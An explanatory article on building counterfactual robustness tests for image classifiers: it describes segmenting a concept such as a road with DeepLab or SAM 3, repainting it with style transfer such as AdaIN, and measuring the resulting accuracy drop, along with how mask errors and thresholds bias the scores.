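# Synthetic robustness tests for image classifiers made with segmentation and style transfer

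## Why test classifiers on altered photographs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "school bus" or "bedroom". Robustness tests measure how accurate it remains on pictures unlike the ones it learned from. A computer can make such pictures by finding one thing in an existing photograph, such as the road, and changing only its appearance, for instance to snow. Comparing the classifier's predictions before and after the change gives evidence about whether they depended on the road. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, automated this procedure with ready-made models, so an existing collection can yield thousands of altered photographs without anyone taking or labeling new ones.

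### What a test set measures

A classifier learns to recognize a bus from labeled examples rather than from a programmed definition. Training adjusts its internal weights, usually millions of them, until its outputs match human labels on a large collection of photographs. Two such collections supply most of the images used in this research.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs of objects. The version that researchers use most comes from an annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It covers 1,000 categories, 120 of them breeds of dog, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and paid crowd workers voted on whether each one showed its category. A manual check of 1,500 test images found only five labelling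 errors. The organisers do not release the test labels, and most papers use the 50,000 validation images as the test set when they report accuracy.

Places-365 is a collection of scene photographs with about 1.8 million training images in 365 categories, such as bedroom, field and forest (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016, *Places*). Each label names the place rather than an object in it. This matters when photographs are altered, because grass is part of what makes a place a field, whereas it is only background in a photograph of a croquet ball.

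Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly, on a held-out test set of labelled images not used in training. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that this practice assumes a classifier with few errors on the test set will also make few errors on future images from the same distribution, roughly the same kinds of source in the same proportions. The assumption does not cover images from other distributions.

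Cows are the standard example of what can go wrong. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that if most cows in the training photographs stand on grassland, a classifier can label cows successfully by detecting grass. This works just as well on the held-out photographs, because those cows stand on grassland too, so a high score doesn't show whether the classifier learned anything about cows. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which means that a class is linked to something that usually accompanies it, and relying on that link helps on the training data but fails when one appears without the other.

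An image classifier can miss a familiar object when the background is unusual. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial image tagger on cows in different settings. For cows on an alpine pasture, the tagger output "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal.

Those are single pictures, but Beery, Van Horn and Perona also measured error rates in the same paper. They used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets them off, so the background at each camera hardly changes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06 percent of images taken on different days at the same locations, and 41.04 percent of images from locations that were absent from training.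 Testing only at the familiar locations would have missed the higher error rate.

Vision-language models, a newer kind of model that takes an image and a written question and outputs text, also have this problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test on images that kept an object's usual surroundings or other cues but lacked the object. The baseline model reported the absent object as present in 56 to 65 percent of cases. The baseline appears to be LLaVA-1.6-7B, which is small and old by 2026 standards, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

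### New photographs, corrupted images and single changes

A tester who suspects that a classifier depends on context needs pictures with different contexts. The most direct approach is to take or collect new photographs. These form a natural test set, a set of photographs without synthetic changes.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tests classifiers on photographs that crowd workers took of household objects at home. For each picture, a program randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. Randomising these properties breaks the usual links between an object and its surroundings, so a classifier can no longer rely on them. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45 percent worse on the new photographs.

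Real photographs are highly relevant for testing because a deployed classifier will have to handle them, but they are expensive to collect. For ObjectNet, 5,982 workers submitted 95,824 images, of which 50,000 passed checking. Many workers who did not own an object photographed a picture of it on a screen, which spoiled 23 percent of the images. At about a minute and a half per object and $10 an hour, the wages alone come to roughly $24,000.

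Some situations are also hard to photograph. Barbu and colleagues could not ask people to damage or permanently alter their belongings, which rules out photographing a car with wooden wheels. Santurkar and colleagues point out that it is hard to get cows to pose in a variety of environments. When they searched Flickr for vehicles and traffic lights on snowy roads, they found around 20 usable pictures for most of their classes, but only nine for traffic lights.

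Natural test sets also give the tester limited control. Even ObjectNet randomized only the room, viewpoint and rotation, and left everything else to the worker. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argued that Barbu and colleagues should have run classifiers on only the region around the target object, not on whole scenes cluttered with other objects. If that is right, some of the drop in accuracy comes from clutter and not from the unusual rooms and rotations.

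A much cheaper approach is to take existing test photographs and corrupt them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote algorithms for 15 kinds of damage, among them noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They applied all 75 combinations to the ImageNet validation images and called the result ImageNet-C. Their measure of robustness is the classifier's average accuracy over the corruptions:

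$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, and $c$ a corruption from the set $C$. The tester controls the exact type and amount of damage, the labels carry over from the original images, and the tests require only computing time. They also measure how much accuracy a classifier loses under corruption, which ordinary accuracy doesn't show. Between AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and the later ResNet-50, the error on clean ImageNet images fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in the accuracy lost under corruption.

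Corruption algorithms are limited because they don't take into account what is in the picture. Blurring a photograph of a cow on grass blurs both, so a drop in accuracy cannot show which of them the classifier was using. Similarly, ImageNet-C's "snow" corruption draws falling flakes in front of the whole scene but cannot put snow on the road.

Changing one thing in a photograph avoids this problem. The tester chooses a concept, such as grass, road or wheel, and how to change it. A concept is a nameable thing or surface that can be marked out as a region of pixels. The rest of the photograph and its label stay the same. Like a corruption suite, the method needs only computing time. Santurkar and colleagues could evaluate a classifier on one kind of change, across all concepts and classes, in under eight hours on a single graphics card.

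The drawback of altering photographs is that the editing can go wrong. The programs that find and repaint the concept make mistakes, and they can leave editing artefacts, which are unintended traces such as a blur or a halo at the edge of the road. An artefact can change a prediction by itself. The tester must also check for label preservation, which means that the image's correct class stays the same after the change. A car on a snowy road is still a car, but a poodle with the texture of gravel may no longer be recognisable to anyone as a poodle, and a field that turns white may count as a different kind of scene.

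### One photograph through the pipeline

A tester starts with a photograph of a racing car on an asphalt road, which a classifier labels correctly. A segmentation model, which predicts what each pixel belongs to, produces a mask that marks each pixel as road or not road. A style-transfer model then redraws the road with the colours and textures of a photograph of snow, while keeping the layout of the original. The pixels outside the mask should stay the same, so the new image shows the same car, from the same angle and in the same light, on a road that looks snowy. The tester runs the classifier on this image to see whether it still outputs "racing car". If it outputs "snowmobile" instead, something about the repainted region was enough to change the prediction.

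Semantic segmentation labels every pixel by category, so all the wheels in a picture form one region, while instance segmentation also separates individual objects, so each wheel has its own mask. Style transfer was the natural tool for the repainting in 2021. Some newer test suites use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, usually guided by text and sometimes by a mask.

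To build a test set, the tester fixes one concept and one kind of change, such as road and snow or wheel and wooden. This combination is a concept-style pair. The pipeline then applies the same change to every photograph in the collection in which it finds the concept. The basic score is the accuracy drop, the accuracy on the original images minus the accuracy on their altered versions, counting only images that contain the concept. With $n$ such images $x_i$, their altered versions $x'_i$ and correct labels $y_i$, it is

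$$\text{accuracy drop}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x'_i)=y_i]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. As an invented example, suppose that 40 photographs of racing cars contain road, and that a classifier labels 32 of them correctly before the change and 22 after it. Accuracy falls from 80 to 55 percent, which is an accuracy drop of 25 percentage points.

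### Did the road matter?

Suppose a tester collected 40 real photographs of racing cars on snow, and the classifier's accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on those than on ordinary photographs. Besides the snowy road, the winter photographs would also have dimmer light and snow on the bonnet, and the cars might be further away. Any of these differences could have caused the drop, and a single accuracy figure cannot separate their effects.

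Even when new test photographs are collected very carefully, it is hard to tell why classifiers do worse on them. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy came out 11 to 14 percent lower than on the old test set. Chance could explain only about one percentage point either way for a test set of that size. If years of tuning classifiers to the old test set had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. That left some systematic difference between the two sets of pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. The accuracy figures do not show what made the other images hard.

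The visible background probably does not fully explain why classifiers make more errors on camera-trap pictures from new locations. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, errors became much rarer. Yet the error rate still more than doubled at new locations, from 8.14 to 19.56 percent. The lighting and the camera also differ between locations, and the animals may appear at different distances.

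The main advantage of altered photographs is that they come in matched pairs. Each pair consists of an original image and a version that is identical except for the intended change and any side effects of the editing. The altered version serves as a counterfactual. It approximates the picture the camera would have taken if, for example, the road had been snowy and everything else had been the same. A tester can run the same classifier on both versions. An ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same pixels and keeps no memory of earlier images, so if the outputs differ, the altered pixels caused the difference. Medical researchers can't make this comparison directly, because they can never observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug. Instead, they compare groups of patients and hope that the groups are alike.

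That conclusion is secure but narrow. The altered pixels include any artefacts, so the cause may be a halo rather than the snow. Changing how a thing looks is also different from removing it. Santurkar and colleagues sometimes describe a drop in accuracy after restyling grass as the effect of grass not being "present", but the restyled picture still has a lawn-shaped region. The drop shows only that the classifier is sensitive to how the grass looks, and a classifier that relied on the lawn's outline could pass the test.

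Researchers now apply the same idea to newer models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) introduces the COVAR dataset, which starts from a base image, such as a photograph of a swan, and makes paired variants that change the background, viewpoint or scale independently. The paper uses it to test 18 variants of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) scores vision-language models by the same accuracy drop, their accuracy on original images minus their accuracy on counterfactual ones. In several of its subject areas, models often gave the answer that would normally be true instead of the one shown in the altered picture, even when they received both pictures side by side.

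### Where the pipeline came from

Santurkar and colleagues at MIT built the pipeline to test a method for repairing classifiers. The method edits the weights in one layer of a trained classifier so that it processes, say, a snowy road as it processes an ordinary one. Their real photographs of vehicles on snow covered seven classes with at most about 20 pictures each, too few to support a general claim about whether such edits worked. So they used the pipeline to produce test cases in bulk from ImageNet and Places-365, and ran them on classifiers of two common designs, VGG and ResNet, with ordinary test accuracies of about 74 to 76 percent on ImageNet and 54 percent on Places-365. They then noticed that the altered images were useful for diagnosis even before any repair. To construct a test case, they had to find a change that made a classifier fail, and a list of such changes, sorted by concept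 and class, describes what the classifier depends on.

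## Finding the concept in each image

To put snow on every road in a photo collection, the pipeline must first find the pixels that show road. ImageNet's labels identify the object in each photo but do not outline the road, so the pipeline uses a segmentation model trained on other photos in which people had marked the regions. Errors in the model's masks carry over into the altered images and can make the measured drop in accuracy larger or smaller.

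### From an image to a mask

A semantic segmentation model classifies each pixel instead of the whole image. Its first part, the backbone, turns the photograph into a coarse grid of numbers that describe the colours, textures and shapes around each point. The last layers compute a score for every concept in the model's vocabulary at each point of the grid, then enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph. Because the grid is coarse, the predicted border between a car and the road can be a few pixels off.

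A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_{i,k}$ is the score of concept $k$ at pixel $i$, and the vocabulary has $K$ concepts, the probability is

$$p_{i,k}=\frac{e^{z_{i,k}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_{i,j}}}$$

The probabilities at each pixel add to 1. To make a mask for one concept, the tester picks a threshold $t$ and keeps the pixels where $p_{i,k}\ge t$. Suppose a pixel next to a tyre gets 0.70 for road, 0.25 for car and 0.05 for pavement. It is in the road mask at a threshold of 0.50, but at 0.80 it is in no mask, so the pipeline does not change it.

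Santurkar and colleagues used two ready-made models. The first was DeepLab, a semantic segmentation network with a ResNet-101 backbone. It was trained on the dataset from *COCO-Stuff* (2016) and can detect 182 concepts. They assigned a pixel to a concept only if the predicted probability of that concept was at least 0.80, so no pixel could count as two concepts.

The second model came from Detectron, an object detection library, and was trained on the LVIS dataset. It can detect 1,230 classes, and its confidence threshold was only 0.15. The two models' thresholds can't be compared directly, because different models can assign the same confidence to predictions of very different reliability. Santurkar and colleagues chose both thresholds by manual inspection. Looking at some masks can rule out a threshold that is plainly too low, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often the masks are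 wrong across thousands of images.

They also counted an image as containing a concept only if the mask covered at least 100 pixels, the area of a 10 by 10 square. That is about 0.2 percent of their ImageNet pictures, which measured 224 by 224 pixels, and about 0.15 percent of the slightly larger Places-365 pictures.

Santurkar and colleagues released their code with the finished segmentations available to download, so other researchers can repeat the tests with the same masks, including any errors in them.

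### Surfaces as well as objects

Santurkar and colleagues describe their models as "instance segmentation", but DeepLab does semantic segmentation, and their example concepts include grass and sea, which don't come as individual objects. The mislabelling has little practical effect, because the pipeline restyles every instance of a concept together and doesn't need to separate one car from the next.

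However, it matters a great deal that one of the models can find surfaces. Researchers distinguish "things" from "stuff". *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) describes a thing as an object with a specified size and shape, while stuff, such as sky or grass, has no defined spatial extent. COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, originally outlined 80 kinds of thing and no stuff. *COCO-Stuff* added 91 kinds of stuff. That makes 171 classes rather than 182, probably because COCO's numbering includes 11 object categories that its released annotations never use.

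A tester using only the original COCO labels could restyle the cow but not the pasture. As *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* points out, stuff classes such as pasture often provide the context cues, so a test of whether a classifier depends on context needs masks for those classes.

### How a wrong mask changes the score

A mask of the road can include part of the car. The style-transfer model then paints snow on that part too, and the classifier may fail because the car itself looks odd. In the invented example of 40 racing cars, the classifier lost ten correct answers, a drop of 25 percentage points. If four of the ten came from photographs with snow painted on the car, the road accounts for only 15 of those points.

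If the mask misses part of the concept, the tester will usually underestimate how much the classifier depends on it. For example, when the mask covers only the near half of the road, the far half still looks like asphalt, and that may be enough for a classifier that relies on asphalt to give the right answer.

Tiny regions also dilute the score. With a minimum of 100 pixels, a picture with a sliver of road in one corner counts as a road picture, although repainting the sliver will rarely change the prediction. If a share $q$ of the images is of this kind and never changes the outcome, and the drop among the rest is $d$, then

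$$\text{measured drop}=(1-q)\,d$$

Adding ten such pictures to the 40 racing cars makes $q$ equal to 0.2 and lowers the measured drop from 25 to 20 points, even though the classifier is unchanged.

When the model misses the concept completely, the image drops out of the test. This probably biases the test toward images that show the concept clearly, because segmentation models have more trouble with regions that are dark, small or partly hidden. Misses also lower any count that relies on the masks. For example, Santurkar and colleagues used a segmentation model to find the ImageNet test images that contain snow. It found 246 out of 50,000, a total that leaves out any images in which it missed the snow.

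If the segmentation model picks the wrong concept, the score is recorded under the wrong concept too. For example, a mask labelled "road" may cover a river. Repainting the river could well reduce accuracy, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the classifier depends on roads. A few such mistakes have little effect on an average over many images, but a systematic confusion, such as between pavement and road in every city scene, is more serious.

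Finally, the segmentation model may have no class for a concept. It then produces no mask, so the tester gets no result for that concept. For example, if the model has no class for shadows, their absence from a list of concepts that a classifier depends on is no evidence that shadows don't matter to the classifier.

Direct measurements of how mask errors affect later steps are rare. *VIGIL* (2026) reports some for a different task, finding mistakes in images where an AI system has placed an object in a new setting. The median number of false alarms about the background was 0.800 per image when the masks were wrong and 0.288 when they were right. For false alarms about missing objects, the figures were 0.911 and 0.058. Wrong masks had no significant effect on how many real mistakes the pipeline found. If classifier tests behave similarly, bad masks will mostly add false findings rather than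 hide real ones, but this still needs to be measured.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold recovers more of the road but also includes more pixels that are not road. The invented figures below are for a road of 10,000 pixels. The last column gives the intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure of mask quality. It is the number of pixels that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers, so a perfect mask scores 1.

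| Threshold | Road pixels found | Other pixels included | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 9,800 | 1,500 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 9,300 | 500 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 8,200 | 100 | 0.81 |

The middle threshold gives the best IoU but may not be the best for testing a classifier, because IoU weights both kinds of error equally and a tester may care more about one. The 1,500 extra pixels at the lowest threshold could lie on the car, which would make the classifier seem to depend on the road when it doesn't. Missing 1,800 pixels at the highest threshold would more likely hide a real dependence. A tester who wants to claim that a classifier depends on roads therefore has a reason to prefer a high threshold, even though it loses some pictures with unusual roads. Running the same test at several thresholds would show how much the accuracy drop depends on this choice.

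Real detectors show the same trade-off. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) compared three sizes of YOLO11, a detector tuned on pictures of apples, with SAM 3, a general model from Meta that finds objects described in a short text prompt. From the smallest YOLO11 to the largest, the number of missed apples fell from 1,537 to 1,237, while false detections rose from 663 to 903. SAM 3, which had no special training on apples, missed 1,393 and made 2,074 false detections. The two larger YOLO11 models did better on both counts, so a more lenient threshold alone does not explain SAM 3's errors. For a test of a single concept, a small specialised model may produce better masks than a large general one.

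### Segmentation from a text prompt

Models like SAM 3 are not limited to a fixed vocabulary. The first two Segment Anything Models, from 2023 and 2024, can return a mask for almost any object, but someone has to mark that object with a click or a box. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) also accepts short noun phrases such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object in the image. People and AI models together checked its main training data, which cover 4 million different phrases. Meta's update, *SAM 3.1*, adds a shared memory for handling several objects together, which matters more for video than for photographs.

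SAM 3 splits the task in two. One part of the network estimates whether the concept is in the image at all, which depends on the whole scene. Another part proposes up to 200 candidate objects and estimates how well each one matches, assuming that the concept is present. The final score for candidate $i$ is the product

$$P(i\text{ matches})=P(i\text{ matches}\mid\text{concept present})\times P(\text{concept present})$$

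A separate output labels each pixel as belonging to the concept or not, so the model can also segment surfaces. In their main benchmark, Carion and colleagues count only predictions with a final score above 0.5.

With SAM 3, the tester can type "gravel path" and no longer needs a segmentation model whose class list includes the concept. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a high-end graphics card, so searching all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one concept would take about 25 minutes.

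The new design can also miss concepts that are present. Suppose a candidate region matches the phrase with a probability of 0.9, but the model gives the concept only a 0.4 chance of being in the image. The product is 0.36, and the model discards the region. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found this with camouflaged objects and edges, where the per-pixel output located the concept but the presence score suppressed the detections. *TAG* (2026) similarly reports that SAM 3's errors are mostly failures to recognise whole objects, rather than the scattered pixel errors common in older models. Accuracy improved when the researchers told the model which concepts were present. A tester who knows that every image in a set contains road can do the same by fixing the presence score at 1, an option that Carion and colleagues mention for counting objects.

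An open vocabulary also makes it easier to get a mask for something that isn't there. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tested this on edited images with 2,146 pairs of prompts, one correct and one misleading. Current models often produced a mask for the misleading prompt. SAM 3's presence score helped in some cases but wasn't enough for one of the three kinds of misleading cue. *CASE* (2026) found that SAM 3 also tends to follow an object's category more strongly than the requested attribute, so a search for wooden chairs may return metal ones too.

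Some phrases have no single correct mask. Carion and colleagues give the example of a mirror, which may or may not include its frame. In a classifier test, the choice of mask determines whether the frame gets repainted. The tester should check how the model masks such a phrase before using the phrase on thousands of images.

### How close the masks come to human ones

People can draw masks too. Santurkar and colleagues made one training example of a snowy road by hand, marking the road in a photograph of a police van. Marking images by hand doesn't scale well. Annotators timed by Carion and colleagues took an average of 236 seconds to mark everything in one image that matched a phrase. At that speed, 1,000 images would take about 66 hours. The phrases were specialised food terms, some of which the annotators had to look up, so marking roads would probably be faster.

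Carion and colleagues also compared SAM 3 with people, on a benchmark where three annotators had marked each image. Their overall score multiplies two parts:

$$\text{overall score}=100\times\text{mask score}\times\text{presence score}$$

The mask score ranges from 0 to 1, shown as a percentage in the table, and measures how well the predicted masks match the human ones in images that contain the concept. The presence score is a correlation, from −1 to 1, that measures how well the model predicts whether the concept is in the image.

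| | Overall | Presence | Masks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 72.8 | 0.94 | 77.0 |
| SAM 3 | 54.0 | 0.82 | 65.9 |
| SAM 3 with two checking models | 62.3 | 0.87 | 71.1 |

SAM 3 reaches about 74 percent of the human score, and the strongest earlier system it was compared with scored 24.6. It trails people by 13 percent on judging whether the concept is present and 14 percent on masks, so both contribute about equally to the gap. The human score is well below 100 because annotators disagree about what a phrase covers, so a predicted mask that differs from a human one is not always wrong.

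The checking models in the last row are language models that can process images. One checks whether the concept is present and the other filters out bad masks. Together they close nearly half of the gap. A classifier test could use the same checks on its masks before any repainting.

These scores mainly concern objects, and performance on surfaces varies much more. Carion and colleagues measured SAM 3's average IoU on datasets that label every pixel, including surfaces. It was 65.2 percent on Cityscapes street scenes and 60.8 percent on a dataset with 59 categories, but only 13.8 percent on one with 847. Confusion between similar categories probably explains part of that low score, and it matters less to a tester who needs only one of them. Still, good results on objects don't guarantee a good mask for an unusual kind of ground.

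If the masks are too poor, a person can improve them with a few clicks. Across 37 datasets, SAM 3's average IoU was 66.1 percent after one click on the object and 85.1 percent after five. SAM 2.1, an updated version of the 2024 model, scored 66.4 and 84.3 percent. SAM 3's outlines are therefore hardly better than SAM 2.1's when a person clicks on the object. Its main advantage is that it can find the object from a phrase.

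### SAM 2 masks in a classifier test

Getting usable masks can take a lot of work, as a small study by Gaisina (2026) shows in *Developing a Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation Method*, a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg. Her pipeline, sam2aug, cuts objects out of ImageNet photographs so that it can retexture, move or resize them. SAM 2 needs a prompt, so sam2aug gives it the boxes that ImageNet's annotators drew around the labelled objects.

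The pipeline can then enlarge the mask by a set number of pixels and blur its edge. The blurred mask $\alpha$ has values between 0 and 1. To retexture an object, sam2aug mixes the original image $I$ with the new texture $D$ at each pixel:

$$I_{\text{out}}=(1-\alpha)\,I+\alpha\,D$$

Well inside the object, $\alpha$ is 1 and only the new texture shows, while at the edge the two images blend. This avoids a hard seam that a classifier might react to, but leaves a thin band where the old and new surfaces mix.

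How much to enlarge the mask depends on the edit. To resize an object, sam2aug first removes it and uses an inpainting model to fill the hole with plausible background. Without enlargement, pieces of the object remained at the edge of the hole and caused the model to reconstruct parts of it, so Gaisina enlarged the masks by 35 pixels. If the same margin were used to cover a road with snow, the snow would extend far up the sides of the cars.

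Gaisina inspected every image and its mask by eye. She dropped the category "oven" because SAM 2 did not separate the ovens fully from their surroundings and left fragments behind. For the resizing test, the box around the object also had to cover between 25 and 75 percent of the picture. Only 55 photographs from 11 classes remained, and all four classifiers in the study had labelled each one correctly. Gaisina acknowledges that this selection makes the images unrepresentative of ImageNet. Santurkar and colleagues could test far more images because their pipeline ran automatically, but they had to accept any mask that passed the two thresholds and met the minimum area.

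Even with these precautions, the editing itself lowered accuracy. In one condition, sam2aug cut out the object, filled the hole and pasted the object back at its original size. ResNet-18, the smallest conventional network in the study, then misclassified six of the 55 photographs, and its accuracy fell from 100 to 89.09 percent. ViT-Base, the most robust classifier, misclassified one. The pipeline also moved each object to the bottom of the picture, so the new position may explain some of these errors. When the objects were half their original size, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 49 percentage points in total, and up to 11 of those may have come from the cutting, filling and moving rather than from the smaller size.

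## Repainting the concept with style transfer

Once the pipeline has a mask of the road, it has to make the road look like snow. The simplest way is to paste a patch of snow from another photograph. Santurkar and colleagues did this by hand for their picture of a police van, covering the road with a snow texture from Flickr. But a pasted patch hides everything on the road, such as shadows, kerbs and lane markings. For their large test sets they used style transfer, which redraws the region instead of covering it. The model takes the layout from the road photograph (the content image) and the colours and textures from a picture of snow (the style image).

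### How a network measures content and style

*Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) defined content and style using VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. Each layer applies a set of filters to the image. One filter may respond to fine pale grain and another to vertical edges. Each filter produces a feature channel, a map with one number, called the activation, for each position in the image. Filters in early layers respond to small details, and those in later layers to larger structures such as a wheel.

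Two images have similar content if the same structures appear in the same places. To measure this, Gatys and colleagues compare the activations in one of the later layers, position by position. If $F_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $j$ in the new image, and $P_{ij}$ is the same activation in the photograph, the content loss is

$$L_{\text{content}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}(F_{ij}-P_{ij})^2$$

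Later layers are fairly insensitive to exact colours and fine detail, so the new image can have a low content loss even if most of its pixels differ from the original.

Style depends on which channels are active together, regardless of where in the picture this happens. For each pair of channels $i$ and $j$, the method multiplies their activations at every position $k$ and adds up the products. The sums form a table called the Gram matrix:

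$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

In an invented example, an image has only four positions, one channel responds to white and another responds to fine grain. If both channels have activations (1, 1, 0, 0), their entry in the Gram matrix is 2, because the white parts are also the grainy parts. If the grain activations are (0, 0, 1, 1) instead, the entry is 0, although the image has just as much white and grain as before. If both channels have activations (1, 0, 1, 0), the entry is 2 again. The Gram matrix therefore records that white and grain occur together but not where, which is why Gatys and colleagues say it captures texture "but not the global arrangement".

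The style loss compares the Gram matrix $G$ of the new image with the Gram matrix $A$ of the style image. For a layer $l$ with $N_l$ channels and $M_l$ positions, and with $w_l$ as the weight of that layer, it is

$$L_{\text{style}}=\sum_l w_l\,\frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

Gatys and colleagues weighted five layers equally, from early to late, so that both the fine grain and the coarser patches of the style image affect the result.

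The program starts with an image of random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total loss, $\alpha L_{\text{content}}+\beta L_{\text{style}}$. It adjusts all the pixels to lower the loss and repeats this many times. Usually no image matches both the content and the style perfectly, so the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ sets the compromise. At a ratio of 0.0001, the result was a textured version of the style painting, with hardly anything left of the photograph. At 0.1, the photograph was easy to recognise but the style was weak. In a robustness test, a ratio that is too low would erase the road's edges and markings, and one that is too high would leave the road looking like asphalt.

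### Why a benchmark needs a faster method

This procedure solves a new optimisation problem for every picture. In *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, Huang and Belongie (2017) report that 500 steps on a graphics card took 14.17 seconds for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. At that speed, applying one style image to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than eight days. Applying all 42 style images that Santurkar and colleagues used would take nearly a year.

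Researchers first avoided this by training a second network to do the repainting in a single pass. The training minimises the same two losses over many photographs, so the slow search happens only once. Such a network took 0.011 seconds per image in Huang and Belongie's comparison. But each network could apply only the styles it was trained on, at first one and later 32, so a tester who wanted to use a new picture of gravel would have to train again.

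Huang and Belongie removed this restriction with adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN). Their system has an encoder, made of the first layers of VGG-19, which turns both images into feature channels, and a decoder, which turns feature channels back into a picture. Between them, AdaIN adjusts the photograph's activations so that each channel has the same mean and standard deviation as in the style image. If $x$ stands for the photograph's activations in one channel and $y$ for the style image's activations in the same channel, then

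$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y)=\text{sd}(y)\,\frac{x-\text{mean}(x)}{\text{sd}(x)}+\text{mean}(y)$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the photograph, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 in the snow picture. An activation of 3 in the photograph is one standard deviation above the mean. AdaIN changes it to $3\times(3-2)/1+5=8$, which is one standard deviation above the new mean. Every position keeps its rank within the channel, which preserves the layout of the photograph, while the channel's level and contrast change to match those of the snow picture.

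The tester can also weaken the style by mixing the old and new activations before decoding them. At half strength, the activation in the example becomes $0.5\times3+0.5\times8=5.5$.

Two numbers per channel can describe a style because a channel can respond to a particular texture. If a channel responds to fine pale grain, a picture of snow will have a high average in that channel. AdaIN gives the photograph the same high average there, and the decoder adds the grain to the image.

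Huang and Belongie also tested indirectly whether these numbers carry style. Style-transfer networks were already known to learn faster when they normalise each image's channels separately instead of across a batch of images, and some researchers thought this was because it removes differences in contrast. The advantage remained when Huang and Belongie gave all the training photographs the same contrast, but became much smaller when they gave them all roughly the same style, as one would expect if the normalisation works by removing style.

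AdaIN has no trainable parameters. Huang and Belongie trained only the decoder, once, on roughly 80,000 photographs and a similar number of paintings, and the system could then apply styles it had never processed before. It took 0.018 seconds per image, so one pass over the ImageNet validation images would take 15 minutes. This excludes the 0.009 seconds needed to encode the style image, but the program can do that once and reuse the stored result for every later photograph.

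AdaIN is faster but loses some quality. It matches the mean and spread of each channel but, unlike the Gram matrix, doesn't capture which channels are active together. Its pictures matched the style about as well as those from 50 to 100 steps of the slow optimisation, as measured by a loss based on means and standard deviations. Huang and Belongie suggest that matching more detailed statistics might improve the results.

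### The network in the 2021 pipeline

Santurkar and colleagues used a ready-made network with a similar design. Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network*, also rescale and shift each feature channel. An activation $z$ in a channel with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes

$$\tilde z=\gamma_s\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_s$$

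In AdaIN, the scale $\gamma_s$ and the shift $\beta_s$ for style $s$ are the standard deviation and mean of the style image's activations. Ghiasi and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict them. This style prediction network compresses the style image to 100 numbers and expands those into 2,758 scales and shifts, which control every layer of the network that repaints the photograph. They trained the two networks together on ImageNet photographs and 79,433 paintings. In a separate version, they replaced the paintings with 5,640 pictures of textures in 47 categories, such as chequered or zebra-like patterns.

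Ghiasi and colleagues used paintings left out of the network's training data to compare their results with those of AdaIN and the slow optimisation. Lower losses are better.

| Method | Style loss | Content loss |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising each image | 11,200 | 90,900 |
| Ghiasi and colleagues | 19,500 | 89,400 |
| AdaIN | 25,600 | 123,000 |

The learned scales and shifts beat AdaIN on both measures, but the comparison somewhat favours the learned parameters. The style loss in the table uses Gram matrices, which Ghiasi and colleagues also used in training, whereas Huang and Belongie trained their decoder to match means and standard deviations. Compared with direct optimisation, Ghiasi and colleagues' content loss is similar but their style loss is 74 percent higher, although they call both losses "comparable".

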